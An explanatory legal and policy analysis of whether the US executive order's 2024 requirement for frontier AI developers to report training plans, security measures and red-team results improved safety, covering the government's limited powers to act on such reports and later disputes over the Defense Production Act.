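# Whether US Frontier AI Reporting Without Power to Halt Models Improved Safety

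## What companies had to report and why its value is disputed

From January 2024 to January 2025, the United States government required the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the Department of Commerce. The requirement came from section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but this requirement placed obligations directly on private companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *The AI Executive Order*.

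President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. People who work on AI policy still disagree about whether the reports made anyone safer, largely because section 4.2(a) gave officials no way to stop a model whose report alarmed them.

### Frontier models and what their developers know

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A developer builds one through a training run, which involves passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that collected the reports, later defined "training run" broadly in the *Federal Register* (2024) as any process by which a model learns from data using computing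 power, including the fine-tuning that follows the main run. The weights are the valuable product of training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

Developers cannot work out all of a new model's abilities from its design, so they test it. In red-teaming, people try to make a model show flaws or dangerous abilities. A red team might press a model for help with growing a pathogen, or have it find and exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software.

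The developer knows that a run is under way, how well it guards the weights and what its red team found months before outsiders can try the product. The journalists Facundo and Dayen described red-team results as closely guarded corporate secrets and compared the situation to that of driverless cars, where California suspended the operator Cruise after it withheld video of a crash involving a pedestrian. A government that relies on public releases learns about a dangerous ability late, possibly only when someone misuses it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first survey of AI companies in January 2024. The law firm Akin, in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), described the survey's purpose as giving the government key information about some of the companies' most sensitive projects.

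### What section 4.2(a) demanded

The duty on developers, in section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, applied to any company that was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights), be trained on broad data and be useful across many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. The White House's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching such abilities.

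These companies had to supply information "on an ongoing basis" about the following:

- **Training.** Current and planned work on training or developing such models, with the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process against sophisticated threats.
- **Weights.** Who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them.
- **Red-teaming.** How the finished model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response, such as adding mitigations.

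The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

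A critic writing in DC Journal objected that companies did not have to run any tests, only to report those they chose to run, and that the safety measures they reported did not have to meet a minimum standard. The interim wording, "any red-teaming they had conducted," supports the objection about testing, since a developer that never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to report. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is less explicit on this point, but it does not plainly require testing either.

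Section 4.2(a)(ii) created a separate duty to report large computing clusters, the collections of linked chips on which developers train models. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied even to owners with no model of their own.

Biden left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and he set interim thresholds. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster counted if it was in a single data center, had internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

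Morrison Foerster compared the thresholds with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train. The general threshold was about 318 times higher, and the biological threshold was about a third of GPT-3's total. A cluster at the reporting limit would hold around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At its theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, it would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real runs reach only part of that speed, but even at a third of it, training would take about five weeks. The government could therefore use the cluster reports to identify who could train a covered model within weeks, whether or not the owner had announced a plan to do so.

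Computation is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The threshold was too high to cover any model then on the market. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* welcomed the order at first, but became much less positive once the full text showed that the red-teaming disclosures would not cover existing services such as ChatGPT. The exclusion was deliberate, as a Biden official had explained at a briefing that the order would not cover current models but probably would cover the next generation of leading ones. That generation arrived more slowly than the remark might suggest. In September 2024 BIS still put the threshold above "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Few finished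 models can therefore have triggered the red-teaming duty in the first months, and the mandatory part of the early reports probably dealt mostly with plans, security and hardware.

### From order to revocation

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the requirement. BIS met the deadline by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), the White House said it had compelled the reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law giving the president powers over industry for the national defense. On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have made reporting quarterly.

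Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, six days short of a year after the survey went out. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among many revoked orders and tells two senior advisers to review what agencies had done under them. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) that the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it, since agencies had already written their studies and recommendations. Her description fits the studies, but the reporting requirement was a continuing duty, and Axios (2025) singled it out as the part that had ended.

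The argument resumed in June 2026, when Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government early access to certain new models. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* (2026), access is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days, with an explicit statement that it does not amount to licensing. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained that the administration had found it needed to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (quoted in McCarter & English's *June EO a 'Continuation of White House Approach to AI' Lawyer Says*, 2026).

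### Compelling a report and halting a model

The government could compel companies to report, but section 4.2(a) gave it no power to halt a model, meaning to stop or delay its training or release because of what a report contained. Describing the requirement as reporting "without enforcement" conflates these two powers. A White House spokesperson called the mandate enforceable, and the DPA allows officials to subpoena information and penalizes refusal.

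A company that secretly trained a model above the threshold would have broken the law, but one that truthfully reported that its model gave real help with biological weapons could have released the model the next day and still complied fully with section 4.2(a).

Section 4.2(a) set no safety standard for companies to meet, but officials sometimes spoke as if it did. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told an interviewer in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies "need to meet that bar", according to Carrier Management (2024). The US government can sometimes obstruct a model under other laws. In June 2026 it took export-control action over Anthropic's latest models, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026).

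### The case against the reports

Sceptics make two claims. The first is that the reports repeated what companies were already sharing. In July 2023, three months before the order, leading developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the order as codifying them. The Institute for Law & AI, which supported the reporting rule, also accepted that the companies already shared some safety information with the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer, however, described the order as going further than the commitments because it compelled disclosure.

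These descriptions are compatible because a legal duty can have the same content as a promise and still matter if the company would otherwise have broken the promise. Testing the duplication claim properly would require comparing the compelled reports with what the same companies published or shared voluntarily, then checking whether the sharing continued after January 2025. The comparison is difficult because the DPA keeps the reports confidential and the public knows little about how the exchanges worked.

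The sceptics also claim that reporting changes nothing without a power to halt models. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), an essay urging more lobbying for AI safety laws, argued that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, since a company could report that its model seemed risky and release it anyway. Another commenter replied that having to report bad things gives a company a strong incentive to reduce them.

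The legal texts settle what officials could have done with an alarming report, but not whether companies behaved differently because they knew officials would read the results. Answering that second question requires either a documented case of a developer changing its plans or evidence from other industries with similar disclosure rules.

### The case for the reports

Defenders cite three benefits that do not require a power to halt models. Precedent was the first to attract attention. An expert quoted by Fortune (2023) thought Biden had prepared the industry for further regulation by tying the reporting duty to the DPA, and the Institute for Law & AI called the later proposed rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was less enthusiastic. His *On the Executive Order* (2023) found very little concrete action in the order, only a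 foundation for future action.

The order's value as a precedent depends on whether legislators later borrowed its thresholds and categories, and whether companies accepted duties they might have fought in 2023. There are reasons to doubt that value, since Morrison Foerster expected a debate over whether the president had the authority to compel these disclosures, and it took only one signature to end them. The precedent may even have done harm. The sceptic in the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* thought that acting through one party's president, without Congress, made it harder to pass the stronger measures that should have followed.

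The government's main justification for the reports was situational awareness, meaning knowledge of which powerful models exist or are on the way, what they can do and how well their developers protect them. In the proposed rule, BIS said it needed to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them, and what dangerous abilities an adversary might use. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the rule for the "valuable visibility" it would offer, and in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements* (2024) urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. The Institute for Law & AI added that officials learn what to ask and how to interpret the answers only by collecting such information for a while.

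Evidence that officials learned something new from a report and then used it in a decision would support this claim. Merely having the report on file is weak evidence. If new models kept surprising the government after the revocation, that would also suggest it had lost something valuable.

The remaining claim is that the requirement gave the government an emergency channel, meaning an established, legally backed way to learn quickly of a dangerous development and then act under some other power. Two defenders of the requirement evidently thought this channel too slow for an emergency when they commented on the proposed rule. The think tank IAPS warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might miss sudden breakthroughs, and asked for additional reports outside the schedule. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with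 extreme risks, wanted companies to disclose unforeseen model behavior within a week. Judging whether the channel could have worked anyway requires examining deadlines, legal powers, and how officials have since learned of dangerous models in real cases.

No controlled comparison exists for any of the five claims. BIS applied the requirement to every US developer above the thresholds at once, so no similar group of American companies was exempt. At most 15 companies were involved and their reports are confidential, which leaves researchers almost no data for comparing models just above 10^26 operations with models just below. Morrison Foerster also expected some developers to stay just under the line deliberately, which would bias the comparison even with more data. Comparing company behavior before and after the order would not isolate its effect, because the voluntary commitments came three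 months earlier, the new US AI Safety Institute began building its own testing arrangements with developers during the same period, and the models were changing quickly.

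## Legal analysis of what the government could do with an alarming report

A hypothetical company finishes training a model above the 10^26 threshold in autumn 2024. Its red team finds that the model gives people with no laboratory training real help in growing and spreading a pathogen. The company reports this truthfully to BIS, describes the filters it has added, and plans to launch the model in three weeks. Section 4.2(a) was meant to bring such findings to officials' attention, but it gave them no instructions for responding. They would have had to look to the statute behind the requirement, and then to other laws that Congress wrote for different problems.

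### Section 705

The order invoked the DPA without naming a provision. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written before BIS proposed its rule, identified the provision as section 705, based on the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require companies to file reports and keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take sworn testimony. An earlier executive order had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department.

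After reading the pathogen report, BIS could therefore have demanded much more detail. Its staff could have subpoenaed the red team's transcripts, questioned the lead tester under oath, and visited the data center to see how well the company was guarding the weights. They would first have had to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already had adequate data. This second requirement bears on the sceptics' complaint that the reports were redundant, because a company that had already given another agency the same test results could have argued that section 705 did not entitle BIS to ask for them again.

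Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set the fine at that level in 1992, and it is negligible for a company that spends many millions of dollars on a training run, but prison is a serious threat to an executive who decides to hide a result. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt.

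The next section of the DPA lets the president ask a court for an injunction against anyone who has violated the act or is about to. Of the act's enforcement provisions, this comes closest to a power to halt, but it covers only violations of the act, and the hypothetical company has not committed one. If the company had hidden its results, the violation would have been failing to report them, and the obvious remedy would have been an order to file the report.

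The confidentiality rule narrowed the government's options further. If a company asks for confidential treatment, or the president considers the information confidential, officials may not publish or disclose it. An official who willfully discloses it risks the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to report. BIS therefore could not ordinarily have warned hospitals, DNA-synthesis companies or the public about the model.

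The one exception, which has had little attention in the debate over the reports, is that the president may release the information after determining that withholding it "is contrary to the interest of the national defense". Biden could have used this power to announce, without the technical details, that the company was about to launch a model that helped with biological weapons. Disclosure was the only action that section 705 itself let the government take in response to the contents of a truthful report. Such an announcement might have embarrassed the company into waiting, but it would not have legally required it to wait.

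### The dispute of November 2023

Officials had suggested that the government could do more. The day after Biden signed the order, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC that her department would make companies disclose their safety precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough", and that it planned to hold them accountable. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Time journalist Will Henshall (2023) pointed out that the 63-page order did not specify what would happen if a company reported a dangerous model. He asked several experts what they expected, and they disagreed.

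Helen Toner, a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, said it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a model failed its safety tests. She said the order's basic purpose was to inform the government, because a few companies were saying that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous. She thought the order put "the ball in Congress's court" for anything stronger.

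Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to prevent the model's deployment or even order the company to delete it. He reasoned that the government had recently used the DPA to force companies to make things against their will, and could also force them to stop making things.

Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and the Army, took a narrower view of the law. He considered it "very aggressive" to use the DPA even for disclosure, and thought that acting against the developer of an unsafe model "would be a stretch" and might bring a legal challenge. He did not expect companies to challenge the reporting itself, because almost all the affected companies were already working with the government voluntarily.

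The Commerce Department could judge a company's precautions inadequate, but the order set no penalty for inadequate precautions. Blocking or deleting a model, as Hammond predicted, would therefore have required some power other than the power to collect information.

### Priorities and allocations under Title I

If a report alarmed the government, the obvious authority to consider would be Title I of the Defense Production Act, which contains two powers. The priorities power lets the president require a company to perform certain contracts ahead of its other work. The allocations power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities as he considers necessary for the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations for both. Government contracts can carry a "DO" or "DX" rating. A company must put any rated order ahead of its unrated ones, and a DX order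 ahead of a DO order.

Title I does not mention banning a product, so officials who wanted to delay the pathogen model would have had to do it indirectly. LawAI described two ways the government could theoretically do this. It could order a company that did not meet government safety requirements to prioritize work other than developing dangerous models, or it could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met BIS's licensing conditions.

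In the hypothetical case, a chip allocation order would have come too late to affect training, which was already over. Running a model for millions of customers also takes a lot of chips, so the order might still have reduced the size of a commercial launch. It could have done almost nothing to stop a company from posting the weights online, since copying a file takes very little computing power.

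LawAI thought such a use of Title I would be "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. Its main evidence was that even during the COVID-19 pandemic, a severe and widely recognized emergency, officials used the priorities power in the traditional way, to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. In the pathogen case, they would have been using it to prevent a product.

Some official guidance suggests otherwise. The interagency committee that coordinates the use of Title I has said that Title I powers can protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. A model that helps people build biological weapons raises at least two of those concerns.

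The findings the statute requires pose a further difficulty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview for members of Congress, the president must find before using Title I that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Those findings suit a shortage of chips but not a finished model, which its owner can copy at will and which the government wants fewer people to have.

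Blanchard's "stretch" describes the legal position better than Hammond's reading does. Hammond was right that the language of Title I is very broad, and a determined administration could have tried to use it. An order to delete the model would be even harder to justify, since Title I's priorities and allocations powers don't involve destroying anything.

### Export controls

Export controls would have been a more practical tool. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a license to send certain goods, software and data abroad. It could add a type of model weights to its list of more than 3,000 controlled items.

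The regulations also restrict items based on how they will be used, whether or not they are on the list. An exporter needs a license if it knows, or has reason to suspect, that an item will contribute to biological weapons. Americans also need a license to "support" the development of such weapons, which includes performing any contract or service they know may help. The pathogen report would have mattered here because a company that had described the danger to BIS in writing could hardly claim to be unaware of it. BIS would still have had to connect that general knowledge to particular users or uses.

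BIS can apply these rules very quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular action without the usual public consultation. On 26 August 2022 it sent one to Nvidia, immediately restricting sales of certain chips to China and Russia. A similar letter could have reached the hypothetical company well within its three weeks.

LawAI considered nearly the same situation, asking whether BIS could stop a developer from publicly releasing a model that BIS had decided would help terrorists or foreign governments create biological weapons. It found no clear answer. The regulations generally exempt software that anyone can obtain without restriction, so they ordinarily cannot prevent an open release.

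If BIS removed that exemption for model weights, the change would raise First Amendment problems. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they were prior restraints (government bans on speech before it takes place). LawAI suggested that the government might have a stronger case for restricting model weights, since weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. The courts have not settled to what extent that argument holds.

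BIS would have found it easier to act against a company that kept its weights private, because it can generally restrict proprietary software in the same way as physical goods. This is perverse from a safety point of view, because the government had more legal power over developers who could still withdraw a model or change its filters than over those planning to publish weights that nobody could recall.

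Even a successful export restriction would not have covered most domestic sales, because selling a service to an American customer is not an export. Such a customer might be just as dangerous as a foreign one. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States does count as an export, so the restriction could have complicated a developer's own research if it employed foreign staff.

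LawAI judged new uses of export controls for AI oversight "likely in the near future", its most confident forecast for any of these powers. The government's action over Anthropic's models in June 2026 confirmed that forecast.

Export controls offer the best legal support for the claim that the reports created an emergency channel. BIS ran the section 705 surveys, the Title I priority system and the export controls, so an alarming report would have gone directly to the bureau that could issue an "is informed" letter, without anyone having to persuade another agency to get involved. But the letter's legal authority would have come from export law, and BIS could have sent the same letter after learning of the danger from a voluntary briefing or a newspaper. The reporting requirement could have added only a better chance of BIS finding out in time.

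### Emergency economic powers and other statutes

Using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would have required the more dramatic step of declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. After that declaration, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national.

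Elsewhere, Biden's order relied on IEEPA when it told the Commerce Department to make American cloud-computing providers verify their foreign customers. That part of the order used an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. A model that helps with pathogens has little to do with that declaration, so Biden would probably have needed to declare a new emergency.

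LawAI included IEEPA among the more promising existing powers. It suggested that the government could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. It also warned that the act exempts "information" and "informational materials", and that it is unclear whether these include model weights. As with export controls, the hypothetical company could still have launched only to American customers.

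Several other laws look relevant at first but offer less:

- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and some of its settlements have required companies to delete models that they built with illegally collected data. This is the closest American precedent for the deletion that Hammond imagined. LawAI thought the commission was unlikely to use the power as a licensing system, and commentators have called it an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.
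- **Federal funding.** The government can attach safety conditions to its contracts, possibly including a ban on releasing large models before an expert has certified them. A developer could avoid the conditions by refusing federal money.
- **Communications law.** Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices in a war or national emergency. It might conceivably cover data centers, but no president has ever used it, and LawAI considered its use for AI unlikely.
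- **Biological weapons law.** LawAI placed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act and the federal program that controls dangerous pathogens among its less promising options, despite their subject.

LawAI asked whether existing powers could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, and its short answer was "no". Such a system would require broader powers than delaying one model for a few weeks. For the hypothetical company, the government could probably have obstructed foreign sales and might have interfered with a large commercial launch, but it had no dependable way to stop a domestic launch or an open release. Officials could always have asked the company to wait, and the threat of a long legal fight might have persuaded it to agree.

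### Whether the DPA authorized the reports at all

Some critics thought Biden had exceeded his powers just by demanding the information. LawAI recorded objections from Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbying groups. No company had sued when LawAI wrote, and the order's revocation in January 2025 removed the most obvious reason to sue.

One objection was that the DPA concerns production, not restriction. This objection is legally dubious according to LawAI's analysis, and the text of section 705 supports that view, since it only lets the government collect information. The objection would have had much more force against an attempt to halt a model under Title I.

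The author also rejected critics' argument that AI did not amount to a national emergency. Section 705 does not require one, and Congress has repeatedly widened the DPA's definition of "national defense" to cover more than military production.

The historical objection is more serious. BIS had mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense, and had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994. Those surveys, called industrial base assessments, recorded the state of an industry at one time, whereas Biden wanted companies to keep reporting indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. LawAI accepted that Biden's use was unusual and that it raised troubling questions about executive overreach.

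Bush's remark had no legal force, and Congress later moved in the opposite direction. In 2003 it amended section 705 to say explicitly that the president may gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, with no exception for peacetime. Critics could still argue about purpose. A survey of industrial capacity would naturally cover how many companies can train a frontier model and how well they protect it, but less obviously whether the model helps amateurs make pathogens. BIS could answer with the defense reasons it gave in its proposed rule.

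The government would probably have won a case about the survey. A permanent quarterly rule would have been riskier because it departed further from past practice. But the statute authorizes the president to require "reports and the keeping of such records", which is hard to read as permitting only one-time surveys.

### The 2026 threat against Anthropic

Defenders of Biden's use of the DPA hoped it would lead to stronger safety rules, but its first major test as a precedent was a dispute over military use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that Pentagon AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

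In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) concluded from the available reporting that Hegseth probably had Title I of the Act in mind. He called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII to gather information.

Rozenshtein argued that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. Because the government had already applied the DPA to AI developers, the company would find it harder to claim that the act did not cover AI at all. But a statute can cover an industry without making every demand under it lawful. Biden's example supported a demand for information and had little bearing on whether the government could force a company to supply a product. This distinction limits the precedent's harm to Anthropic more than it helps the company.

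The outcome of a legal fight would have depended on what exactly the Pentagon demanded. Rozenshtein distinguished several possibilities:

- **Priority access.** The government could require Anthropic to serve it before other customers. This power is well established, and the parties were not arguing about it.
- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The Pentagon could say that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its usage limits were part of the service, so a version without them was a product it had never sold. Rozenshtein thought the question was open, though the breadth of the allocations power arguably favored the government.
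- **A retrained Claude.** The government could demand that Anthropic remove restrictions from the model itself. This looks much more like ordering a new product, which the DPA does not clearly authorize. It could also raise a First Amendment claim, if a court regarded training decisions as a form of expression.

Regulations under the DPA normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also skeptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein noted that the Supreme Court had recently used this doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Trump had imposed those tariffs under IEEPA, so the decision should also make it harder to stretch that act to cover AI models.

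Rozenshtein and LawAI differ on how often governments have used the broader parts of Title I. Rozenshtein wrote that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the compelled-contracting and allocation powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. LawAI wrote that no government had used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War. This may be partly because they define allocation differently, since Rozenshtein discusses it together with compelled contracts. They agree that courts have had very little opportunity to define its limits.

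The same analysis can be applied to the pathogen report, although Rozenshtein did not discuss such a case. Title I is written for a government that wants to get something from a company. Hegseth wanted a model with fewer restrictions and had at least an arguable claim to it. To keep a model off the market, an official would have to treat a ban as a "condition" on the allocation of a service. That reading is possible, but the text and history support it less than they support anything the Pentagon asked for.

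Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who observed that a potential power can sometimes provide enough leverage without anyone invoking it. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might be relying on this, since he needed only a credible threat. The same leverage is the best argument that officials could have acted on an alarming safety report, because a developer might well have agreed to a delay to avoid finding out how far Title I extended.

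That leverage was not enough in Anthropic's case. The government then used another power, designating the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Rozenshtein had already pointed out the tension between that label and a DPA order, which would have implied that Anthropic's technology was essential to the national defense.

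Courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August 2026 a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. These cases concern the designations, so the scope of Title I remains as uncertain as it was before the threat.

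The precedent claim is therefore true only in a limited sense. Biden showed that a president could use section 705 to question AI developers and that they would answer without suing, and a later president could do the same. But the episode produced no binding court ruling and gave the government no new power over unsafe models.

After Biden's order, the first prominent attempt to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) on AI was the Pentagon's threat to make a developer drop safety restrictions. Some of the Republicans' earlier criticism of Biden's "overreach" would have applied much more strongly to that threat. It would be unfair to blame the order for it, since Title I had been available to every administration for decades. But if the order established that the DPA covers AI, the Pentagon could benefit from that too.

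### The DPA after September 2026

A future president can copy Biden's method only while section 705 remains in force. The DPA has always had an expiry date, and Congress has recently extended it for short periods. In December 2025 it moved the date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress then renewed the Defense Production Act again, but only for ten weeks. A stopgap funding bill changed the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed the bill 370 to 48 and sent it to the White House (Edwards, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*, 2026). In October, the Energy Department was still announcing new projects under the act, including $42 million for a natural gas pipeline (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed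 energy projects*, 2026).

At the end of November, Congress had not passed another funding bill. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted Senator Mike Rounds as expecting another stopgap lasting until February or March. Such a bill could extend the DPA again, as the last one did, but extending government funding does not automatically extend the DPA.

Congress is also considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

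The bill would let the president use Title I priorities only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president could therefore not use them in response to a report about a dangerous model without first declaring an emergency. The same requirement would have applied to Hegseth's threat.

If the DPA lapses, the power to demand reports might outlast the rest of it, because section 705 applies while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But a president would have a weak legal basis for using those words to start a new reporting program. The U.S. Code marks section 705 itself as subject to the act's expiry date. The section also covers only information that helps the government enforce or administer the DPA, and a company could reasonably argue that a lapsed act leaves nothing to administer.

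## The public record of what was reported in 2024

These powers mattered only once a company submitted a report. BIS has acknowledged collecting reports only once, through a mandatory survey it issued on 26 January 2024. It later proposed a rule for regular filing but never finalized it. The companies' answers are confidential, so the only public sources on what the government learned are press releases, a Federal Register notice and a few remarks by the officials involved.

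### The survey of 26 January 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the survey at a Stanford University event on the day BIS sent it out. According to Akin's summary, she said companies would have to tell the government about models they trained with significant computing power and about their safety testing. She spoke of companies reporting every time they trained a new large language model, which sounds like a standing arrangement.

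BIS called its earlier exercise a "pilot survey" when it announced the proposed rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also described it as a "one-off survey" of selected companies (Bullock (2024), *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). BIS did not announce a second round before Trump revoked the order, so the continuing duty in section 4.2(a) may in practice have amounted to one questionnaire, plus whatever follow-up BIS conducted in private.

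BIS chose which companies to survey. Its Federal Register notice describes them as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, without naming them or explaining how BIS identified them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that it understood both model developers and providers of computing power had responded. Because BIS surveyed companies it already knew about, the survey could teach officials more about known developers but was a poor way to find unknown ones.

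Even specialists had trouble following events. When BIS published the proposed rule in September, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) could say only that the White House's January announcement appeared to refer to the survey BIS was now describing.

BIS described the survey's contents in general terms, as "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". That would mean training plans, security measures, custody of the weights and red-team results. When the duty began, SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Will Need to Start Reporting Their Safety Tests* reported that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Officials would therefore have struggled to compare red-team results between companies. For example, two companies might both have reported that their models gave little help with biological weapons, even if one had based its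 finding on weeks of work by virologists and the other on a multiple-choice test.

Officials described a limited purpose for the order when critics pressed them. In December 2023 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington State Republican, complained that it "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, answered that the department did not see it as an approval process and that the government needed to understand what the most advanced models could do (Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023)). In a January 2024 interview, White House adviser Ben Buchanan talked about companies needing to "meet that bar", but also said the administration was not trying to "upend the apple cart" and wanted regulators to be prepared.

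### What officials said they received

The fullest official account of the companies' answers is one sentence in an October 2024 press release from the US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. The department wrote that companies had reported the "results of their red-team safety tests", their plans for training powerful models, and any computing clusters they owned that were large enough to train such models.

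The department's account is good evidence that companies responded and that their responses covered both models and hardware, but it is evidence of little else. The department named no companies or models, gave no count and reported no findings, and its three categories closely follow the wording of the order. A reader cannot tell how extensive the red-team results were.

The mention of red-team results is also a little puzzling, because few finished models can have been above the 10^26 threshold by then. Companies may have reported tests on smaller models or on models still in development, or one or two models may have crossed the threshold. The difference affects whether officials learned anything, because they could have tested a model already on sale themselves, but only the developer could tell them about one still in development.

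BIS's own estimates raise a similar doubt. In September 2024, more than seven months after sending a compulsory survey to the companies it thought were building these models, it put the number of companies above the thresholds for models and clusters at "between zero and 15". With complete answers, it should have been able to give a narrower range. BIS also cited a public article by the research group Epoch AI, rather than its own survey, for its remark that the threshold exceeded virtually all models in use.

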